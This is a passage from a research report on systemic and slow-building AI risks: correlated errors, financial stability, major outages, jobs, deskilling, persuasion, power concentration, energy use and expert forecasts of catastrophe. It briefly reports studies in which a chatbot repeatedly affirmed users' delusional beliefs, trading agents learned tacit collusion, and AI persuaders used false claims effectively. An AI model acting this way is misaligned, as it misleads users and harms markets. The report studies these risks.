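A shared error does more damage if people adopt it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro defined an error. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both count as wrong in the same direction.

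Spiro then checked whether forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT's release, using 179 questions that were open both before and after it. They did, but movement towards the correct answer could explain the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real influence. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models were, so they have little reason to copy them. Someone with less expertise, such as a small business owner asking a chatbot about next year's interest rates, may be much more easily influenced.

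### Trading experiments

Finance is a natural place to look for failures that spread, because banks and funds are closely linked and often react to the same news within seconds. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had trading programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. In some conditions, they did so because aggressive trading provoked retaliation. In others, early losses had led all the programs to mistakenly give up on profitable strategies. The second result resembles monoculture, because it depends on programs that learn in similar ways.

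Herding is a separate problem, in which traders ignore their own information and copy one another. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, gave language models a classic laboratory test of herding. The models relied more on their own information than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd. This is only mildly reassuring, because each model in such a test gets its own private signal. A thousand funds that run the same model on the same news may all sell without copying one another.

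### What financial regulators know

In a report to the G20 in October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, said AI could threaten that system through dependence on outside suppliers, correlations in markets, cyberattacks, and weaknesses in models and how firms govern them. The FSB (2025) also examined the AI supply chain, asking how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market has become and how easily a customer could switch.

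Regulators can describe these dangers but have trouble measuring them. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB said that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI. It found supplier dependence and market correlations particularly hard to track, because authorities had little data and firms' use of AI was not transparent. Estimating the risk of a shared failure would require data on both supplier dependence and market correlations.

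The Bank of England reached similar conclusions in April 2025. It worried that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that AI traders with similar strategies could all sell during a crisis. A 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority gives some idea of how concentrated the supply of AI is. The three model providers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions of model providers, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of mentions of cloud providers. Three quarters of the firms that responded already used AI, but they described only 2% of their uses as fully autonomous. The survey doesn't show how many important decisions depended on each supplier, and its figures may be out of date.

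In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund reported a little direct evidence about markets. Investment funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed funds took more than a year. Several of the AI funds also traded more during the turmoil of March 2020, which is consistent with herding, but the funds were too few and too small to establish it. Earlier that year, the Bank for International Settlements had warned, without measuring the effect, that reliance on the same algorithms could make herding and panic selling worse.

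Ordinary stress tests are unlikely to fill the gap. They measure whether a bank would survive a shock such as a one-third fall in house prices, and would not normally reveal that ten banks had used the same model to value the houses. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged British regulators to run stress tests designed for AI. In such a test, regulators might tell all ten banks on the same morning that their main AI supplier had gone offline, or that its last three months of credit scores were wrong, and see which could keep operating.

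FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) describes guidance on which the FSB consulted in June. Two of its 12 practices cover cyber, technology and supplier risks. The FSB has since finalised the guidance. Good practice at each bank should prevent some failures, but every bank could follow the guidance and still choose the same supplier.

### When AI companies lose value

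A crash in the shares of AI companies would be a financial crisis, not a failure of AI systems. If every AI company lost half its market value, the models would still answer questions as before. Conversely, a model could give a thousand hospitals bad advice without affecting its maker's share price until the problem was discovered.

The two dangers often appear in the same warning. In August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers about the possible effect of frontier models on cyber risk. He also raised concerns about investors borrowing to buy shares and bonds while valuations were high and people were optimistic about AI (FSB, 2026). The cyber risk comes from what AI systems can do, and would remain even if shares were cheap. The borrowing and high valuations resemble earlier booms in railways and internet companies.

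A market crash might bankrupt an AI supplier and cut off its customers, and AI traders might turn a modest fall in prices into a crash. But losses on AI shares are not by themselves evidence that AI systems fail together.

### What large outages show

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and emergency call lines failed in parts of the United States. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start and had to be repaired by hand. About 97% of the affected software was running again six days later.

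Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the loss from the outage at about $5.4 billion. It cites a report by Canadian regulators that used the outage as a case study of reliance on a few suppliers. The insurer Parametrix had published the same figure for Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft, so the worldwide loss was probably higher.

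Amazon's cloud service failed in a different way on 20 October 2025, when a fault in the automatic management of internet addresses for one of its databases in Virginia spread to other services that relied on the database. More than a thousand companies, including some British banks, had problems, and full recovery took about 15 hours. AI suppliers have outages too. In June 2025, a routine server update disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours.

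| Failure | Reach | Estimated loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | US stock market | About $1 trillion on paper | Mostly the same day |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | At least $5.4 billion | 97% after six days |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | More than a thousand companies | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses | About 15 hours |

The CrowdStrike and Amazon failures show that one supplier's mistake can stop work at thousands of institutions within minutes, but they are only analogies for a failure of AI. No AI model made a bad decision in either case, and both failures were obvious. If a shared model slightly misjudged the risk of every loan, banks might rely on it for years before anyone noticed. AI would be easier to repair in one respect, because a supplier can restore an earlier version of a model on its own servers without anyone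 visiting 8.5 million machines, but this wouldn't undo the loans already made.

### Hospitals and power grids

Outages in essential services come closer to endangering lives. Researchers at the University of California San Diego checked the networks of 2,232 US hospitals after the CrowdStrike failure and found signs of disruption at 759. CrowdStrike disputed the study, partly because the researchers had not confirmed that each of these hospitals used its software. Many hospitals switched to paper and kept treating patients, but this works only as long as staff remember how to work on paper.

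Many systems reacting in the same way can disturb a power grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused brief dips in voltage. Protective equipment at about 60 data centres switched them to backup power to protect each centre's computers, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. Grid operators then had to stop the voltage from rising too far. The equipment followed simple rules and used no AI. However, AI is driving the construction of many more such data centres, so its heavy use can raise this risk even if no model ever controls a power station.

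The blackout of April 2025 cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and most people had electricity again by the next morning. The authorities linked several deaths to it, some from a generator's fumes. Investigators blamed a chain of rising voltages and disconnections, not AI. Even a blackout this large caused far fewer than a million deaths, because it lasted less than a day.

### How close any failure has come to a catastrophe

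None of these failures came near the death tolls that researchers use to define a global catastrophe. The CrowdStrike outage's $5.4 billion in losses is about a twentieth of the $100 billion at the top of the Delphi study's scale, and less than a thousandth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion threshold. It exceeds California's $1 billion threshold, but that covers damage to property, and most of CrowdStrike's customers lost time and business instead. The flash crash's losses exceeded the Delphi figure for only a few minutes, and only in market value.

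This record is reassuring about ordinary faults but is weaker evidence about rare ones, and institutions depended on AI much less in 2024 than they do now. A failure would probably approach a global catastrophe only if it stopped several essential services in many countries for weeks, or went unnoticed long enough for bad decisions to accumulate.

Better data on dependence would show whether that is possible. For each essential service, regulators would need a map of shared models, like the one Hammond and colleagues suggest, and would need to know how long each institution could work without its model. If 80% of a country's hospitals used one model to sort patients, an outage would be a nuisance if they could all manage without it for a month but an emergency if they could manage for only two days.

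To test for silent errors, institutions could instead run the same difficult cases through their own systems, with their usual instructions, records and human reviewers, and count how often most institutions made the same mistake. Almost all the published correlations between models' errors come from models answering test questions on their own, so nobody knows how much differences in instructions, records and reviewers protect against shared mistakes.

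## Evidence on slow harms to work, knowledge, power and the environment

Investigators would have to look for slow harms from AI in statistics on jobs, skills, beliefs, political power and the environment, because there might never be an outage or a break-in to examine. These statistics also change for many reasons unrelated to AI. To establish the accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes, investigators would have to show not only that each harm exists but also that the harms make one another worse.

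### Work

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths rose about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. That gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

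Firms reduced employment of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. AI is a plausible cause, because the losses were largest in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but this gap halves to 9 points after adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be part of how AI harms these workers, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

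Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI. They argue that beginners working from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI could attribute the effect of remote work to AI. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed the two factors separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and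 was often undetectable.

The timing also fits remote work better than AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. It suggests that the two causes may be connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into separate, written-down tasks that software could later take over. A study by Temple University economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (described in Temple University, 2026).

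When Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their 18-point difference fell only to 15. Their paper counts young people in work in the United States up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler's covers the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work paper had not convinced him because its measures were very indirect. Firms that have called staff back to the office offer a better test. If they start hiring juniors again for jobs that AI can do, remote work was probably the main cause of the decline in junior hiring.

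Whichever explanation is right, mass unemployment has not followed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US government's monthly household survey to check whether recent graduates had unusually high unemployment in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. The survey reaches few people in any one group, so it could miss a modest rise.

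US unemployment was about 4.1% in September 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in November that new claims for unemployment benefit had averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest level since the series began. Goldman's economists still expect AI to displace up to 9% of workers eventually, mostly during downturns. Employment in routine jobs such as clerical work fell during past recessions and did not recover afterwards. If AI displaces workers in the same way, low unemployment in a growing economy is weak evidence about the next recession.

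Even if AI caused the whole gap for young workers, the effect on total employment would be small so far. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations. A gap of 21 percentage points for that group comes to less than 1.2% of jobs in the sample. In one scenario by the economist Doug Elmendorf and two colleagues, 3 million Americans, about 2% of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time. That would be a serious social problem, and by most estimates worse than the damage from Chinese imports in the early 2000s. But 2% is still far below the 40% of jobs that automation eliminates in Kasirzadeh's thought experiment.

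### Skill and judgement

The most direct evidence that professionals lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. Although each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

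Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths without losing any skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so doctors who were used to having help may instead have concentrated less.

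AI also finds growths that doctors would miss. A 2024 review of 44 randomised trials, by Shahab Soleymanjahi and colleagues, found that doctors detected adenomas in about 45% of examinations with AI and 37% without it. If both results applied to one hospital, AI would raise detection by eight percentage points when it was available, and its past use would lower detection by six points when it wasn't. Patients would be better off overall unless the AI was unavailable for more than 57% of examinations. A hospital could therefore reasonably accept some loss of skill. The loss matters most if a shared failure disables the AI in every hospital at once, or if the AI starts missing growths and nobody notices.

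Doctors may also accept bad advice while the software is running, which is called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Real systems may make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the harm but also give people less practice in catching errors. The result weakens the case for relying on human reviewers to stop institutions from making the same mistake.

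The way people use AI also affects what they learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the harm to exam scores. This result is the strongest reason to doubt that heavy use must make people less capable, although students who just want to finish their homework may prefer the ordinary chatbot.

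*Who's in Charge?* looked for loss of judgement outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation on whether it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead to actions the user didn't really want. The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives, colleagues or spies were persecuting them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases.

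The rating measures only the potential for harm. Signs that someone had adopted or acted on a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions the user regretted appeared in 0.018%. These figures could be underestimates, since a person who sends a message the chatbot wrote and later regrets it may never come back to say so. The study also can't show how many users already held the false belief, or whether a friend or a web search would have encouraged them just as much. Most conversations were about harmless things. Programming made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had even a moderate problem, compared with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

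Moderate and severe problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data came only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a company that trained its models to win approval could make the problem worse without meaning to.

None of this is close to a global catastrophe. A patient can die from a missed adenoma, but most adenomas never become cancer, and a hospital that notices the problem can retrain its doctors. Lost skills would threaten civilisation only if people in many countries forgot how to run essential services at the same time, and then lost the AI for longer than it takes to relearn them. The studies so far cover months or less, so the effect on a profession whose members have all trained with AI is still unknown.

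### Shared knowledge

The persuasion experiments that counted against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction have since appeared in a revised version with a new title. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which AI systems or humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in written conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who could choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

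AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, so readers may not filter out AI's errors.

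The effect faded, however. When Hackenburg's group contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the experiment on charitable donations, AI had lost its lead over professional canvassers four and a half months later, and neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had also agreed to take part and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and few voters would give a campaign that much attention.

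Much of the work in real politics is getting people to listen. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and his colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. They concluded that ordinary methods were still much easier to use on a large scale, because a campaign can show an advertisement to someone who doesn't want to talk. Their experiments used models that were less persuasive than today's, so the cost advantage may have grown, but reaching people has not necessarily become easier.

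Fears about fake media in the 2024 elections were also exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections and found that about half involved no attempt to deceive. They thought that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. They are not neutral on the question, and a list of known cases leaves out any deception that went undetected. But there is little sign that AI decided a national election that year.

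A small lasting effect could still matter in a close contest. If a campaign held such conversations with 5% of voters, and each person's view stayed 1.9 points higher, the average across all voters would move by about 0.1 points. That is trivial in most elections, but 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidency in 2000. Ordinary use may matter more than campaigns in the long run. More than a billion people consult chatbots every week, and a slight slant in a popular model would reach its users repeatedly. Hackenburg's experiments measured the effect of single conversations, so they can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people learn to discount them.

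Changing who wins an election is also different from destroying a society's ability to settle what is true. A closer sign of that loss would be people becoming unable to agree on facts they can check, such as whether a bridge has collapsed or how many people died in a flood.

### Power

Concentration in AI is easy to find, but its consequences are much harder to measure. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received about 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. Menlo's figures deserve some caution because of its investment.

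The best argument against expecting permanent dominance is how quickly market shares changed in the same estimates. OpenAI's share fell from about 50% in 2023 to 27% two years later, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Open-weight models add further competition. But competition protects buyers better than it protects other countries, because customers can switch freely between three suppliers while all three remain in two or three cities in one country, subject to one government.

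Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could add to this power. Rich campaigns and governments might get better systems than their opponents. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. Persuasive AI could also have the opposite effect, since a small charity that can't afford professional canvassers could use a cheap chatbot to compete with a large charity.

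Surveillance is the clearest case of AI helping a government to keep power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of unrest in China with the government's purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local authorities bought more of these systems after unrest. People protest more in good weather, but good weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less, which suggests that the technology suppresses protest. The companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more new products, which gives the government better tools to buy in the future.

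This is evidence that AI can make protest rarer, but the Chinese government was not close to falling, so the study can't show that AI would have saved it. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government had spent years buying surveillance equipment, but mass protests still drove her from office in August 2024 after the army declined to suppress them. Cameras can identify people in a crowd, but a government also needs people to act on that information. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when machines can do that too.

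The capture of a state would last only if its rulers could ignore elections and courts, enforce their orders without the willing help of many soldiers and officials, and pass this control to their successors. Existing dictatorships often meet the first condition. The second is the one that AI might change, and analysts could track it by estimating how many people would have to refuse an order before the government could no longer carry it out. If that number fell from tens of thousands to a few dozen technicians, the country would be in much greater danger even if nothing else had changed. The third condition is hard to observe in advance, since many dictatorships have looked secure until their leader died.

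The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. Democracy had been declining since well before ChatGPT, so the trend cannot be blamed on AI, although AI might make it harder to reverse. An existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition would also have to be worldwide, so the captured states would have to include every major power or be able to dominate the rest.

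### Environment

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects them to use 945 to 950 TWh in 2030. Their use grew 17% in 2025 and would grow by an average of about 14% a year from then to 2030. The figures cover everything data centres do, including email and video, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

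Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's roughly 28,000 TWh of electricity in 2024, and the IEA's projection would bring their share to about 3%. The agency expected data centres to account for about a tenth of the growth in world demand up to 2030, less than air conditioning or electric vehicles. The strain is much greater in some places, such as Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

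*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a higher forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, in which data centres need 171 to 219 gigawatts in 2030, up from about 60 in 2023. Running constantly, that capacity would use about 1,500 to 1,900 TWh a year. Actual use would be lower, because data centres don't always run at full capacity, but probably still above the IEA's figure. Even the top of the range would be around 5% or 6% of world demand.

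The strongest evidence on the other side is the IEA's estimate that wide use of existing AI applications, such as tools that run factories and buildings more efficiently, could cut emissions in 2035 by an amount equal to about 5% of all energy-related emissions. That would be several times what the data centres emit. The agency added that such wide use is not guaranteed. Company reports so far show emissions rising. Google's were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite more efficient equipment and large purchases of renewable energy.

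Savings can also disappear through a rebound effect. If AI planned better delivery routes and cut the fuel used per trip by 10%, delivery would become cheaper. If customers then ordered 15% more deliveries, total fuel use would rise by 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). Schön and colleagues look beyond data centres' own use of electricity and water to indirect effects like this. They define systemic environmental risks as harms that come mainly from building AI into industries and infrastructure, and that spread from one sector to another. For instance, AI that made oil cheaper to extract could cause emissions that a count of data-centre electricity would miss.

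The German government funded this assessment as part of a project on the systemic and existential risks of AI. It combines a literature review with six interviews, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste management. Schön and colleagues say that the interviews only illustrate their framework, that one person selected the literature, and that company secrecy and fast-changing technology prevented precise estimates of harm. The assessment is useful as a list of ways AI might damage the environment, but it can't show whether the total damage is large or whether it outweighs the benefits.

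AI's measured electricity use is therefore far too small to cause a climate catastrophe by itself, though it makes existing climate targets harder to meet, as any new source of demand would. A much larger effect would have to come from how AI changes emissions in the rest of the economy, and it is still unknown whether AI raises or lowers them overall.

### Whether the harms reinforce one another

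On the accumulative view, none of these trends has to be catastrophic alone. In a hypothetical example, two harms, such as lost jobs and distrust of institutions, start at the same size, and each would shrink by 10% a year if left alone. If each also adds 5% of its own size to the other every year, both still shrink, by 5% a year. If each adds 15%, both grow by 5% a year and double in about 14 years. A researcher who studied only how fast each harm shrinks by itself would find 10% a year in both cases. The outcome depends on how strongly the harms add to each other, which studies of single trends don't measure.

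The most plausible link in the present evidence is that harm to work could reduce skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced workers have done well in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. People gain that knowledge by first working as juniors, so if firms hire fewer juniors for ten years, they will have fewer experienced people to check AI's work and may rely on AI more as a result. Lambert and Schindler also worry about the supply of experienced workers, but they blame remote work. A shortage would, however, raise skilled workers' pay and give firms a reason to train more of them, so the problem could correct itself, perhaps after several bad years.

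Researchers have measured some links between pairs of trends. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. But their study concerned factory robots rather than AI, and a change in how people vote is not a loss of their power. The Chinese surveillance study comes closer to measuring a feedback loop, since unrest led to purchases that reduced later unrest and helped the suppliers to innovate, but it covers only one technology in one country. None of these studies measured a loop that runs through work, knowledge and power together, which the accumulative argument depends on. Schön and colleagues describe such loops for the environment but do not quantify them.

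The strength of a link also depends on the society. Unemployment reached about 30% in Germany in 1932 and about 25% in the United States in 1933, but only German democracy collapsed. Even a perfect measurement of the link between unemployment and democratic collapse in one country might therefore be misleading about another.

Measuring how these harms interact requires data on at least two of them in the same places over several years. If a region lost jobs to AI early, for reasons unrelated to its politics, researchers could check whether trust, skills or public services there later declined compared with similar regions. To show that the harms reinforce each other, they would also have to check whether that decline led to more job losses.

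| Possible link | What to measure | What would suggest reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Work to skill | Number of trainees, and how well staff do the job without AI | Firms that cut junior hiring later catch fewer of AI's mistakes and hand it more work |
| Work to power | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | Governments whose wage taxes shrink spend less on workers and restrict protest more |
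| Knowledge to power | How many voters get political information from each company's models | Users' opinions shift after a company changes what its model will argue for |
| Power to environment | Exemptions that AI companies win from planning and pollution rules | Companies that gain market share win more exemptions and build faster |
| Environment to work | Electricity prices near large data centres | Other employers leave, and the area comes to depend on the data centres |

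Some of this data already exists. Tax offices know how much revenue comes from wages, and grid operators know what electricity costs. Brynjolfsson's group announced in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that it now updates its main employment figures every month. Tests of how well people work without AI are much rarer, because employers have little reason to take a useful tool away from their staff for a day. Without such tests, nobody can check the first link in the table, and by the time a shortage of experienced people became obvious, training new ones could take ten years.

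## What surveys and forecasts of catastrophe measure

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases. Researchers have instead asked experts and forecasters to estimate it, and the estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%. Some of that gap is real disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from who answered, the definition of catastrophe they were given, and the wording of the question.

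### The Delphi study

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to estimate AI's risks one by one. It covered 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a study in which experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about. The levels ran from negligible to catastrophic, and the forecasts covered the five years to September 2030. An expert might put 60 points on the lowest three levels, 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". Severe harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion, and catastrophic harm began at a million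 deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The summary lists ten areas of harm that could count, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. The study's main results are the average number of points experts put on "catastrophic".

Experts did this once for a world in which companies and governments add no new precautions against AI, and again for one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

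| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | 95% interval | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

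"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a misaligned system. Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With new precautions, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

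Three of those five are slow harms, so the experts did not think of catastrophe only as a sudden event. They were pessimistic about power, for instance, because they thought that the companies developing AI are also the best placed to profit from it, and that technical fixes to a model would not change this.

The drop between the two scenarios is hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in a single sentence because they worried that details would anchor the answers, so one expert may have imagined compulsory audits and another a voluntary code. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by nearly ten percentage points. This may be because experts thought racing between developers was easy to restrain, or because the estimate started high and so could fall further.

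### Why the 24 risks can't be added up

Estimates for separate risks can't simply be combined into the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If every catastrophe fell under the category with the highest estimate, it would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall chance, and they warn against inferring from their results that it is high.

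They also say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not "calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Nobody has checked this for the Delphi experts. The 95% intervals show how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts' estimates are from the truth.

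The averages may also hide how few experts think a catastrophe is likely. If nine experts give a catastrophe a 5% chance and a tenth expert gives it 95%, the average is 14%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163 because people rated only the areas they knew.

### Who the experts were

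People could join the Delphi panel by invitation, through a colleague's nomination, through professional networks, or by volunteering on a public form. They needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of the invitations, from which 163 people completed the survey. The other 109, or 40% of the panel, came through the public form and the networks.

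Specialists in AI risk know more about it than most people, but people who find a risk alarming are also more likely to specialise in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more worried than their peers, and that having experts rate only their own specialism could raise the figures further. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, reviewed its design and employs two of its co-authors. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis, and they have published the data for others to check. The funding is less of a concern than the recruitment, because a bank has no obvious interest in exaggerating the chance of a million deaths.

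### The forecasting tournament

Unlike the Delphi study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included superforecasters, people chosen because they had done very well on short-term questions about politics and economics. The rest of its 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear war. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams. The tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

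The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, while the superforecasters' was about 2%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Months of debate did little to bring the groups' estimates closer, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments can't fully explain the gap.

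The tournament's estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% among superforecasters to 0.35% among AI specialists. The Delphi experts' figure for dangerous capabilities alone is 60 times the specialists' estimate and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues point out that the threshold for a catastrophe in the tournament was about 800 million deaths, while the top level of their own scale began at 1 million.

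### From one million deaths to 800 million

Whether the two sets of estimates conflict depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size rises. The following calculation is only an illustration. Analysts often describe the size of wars and other disasters with a power law:

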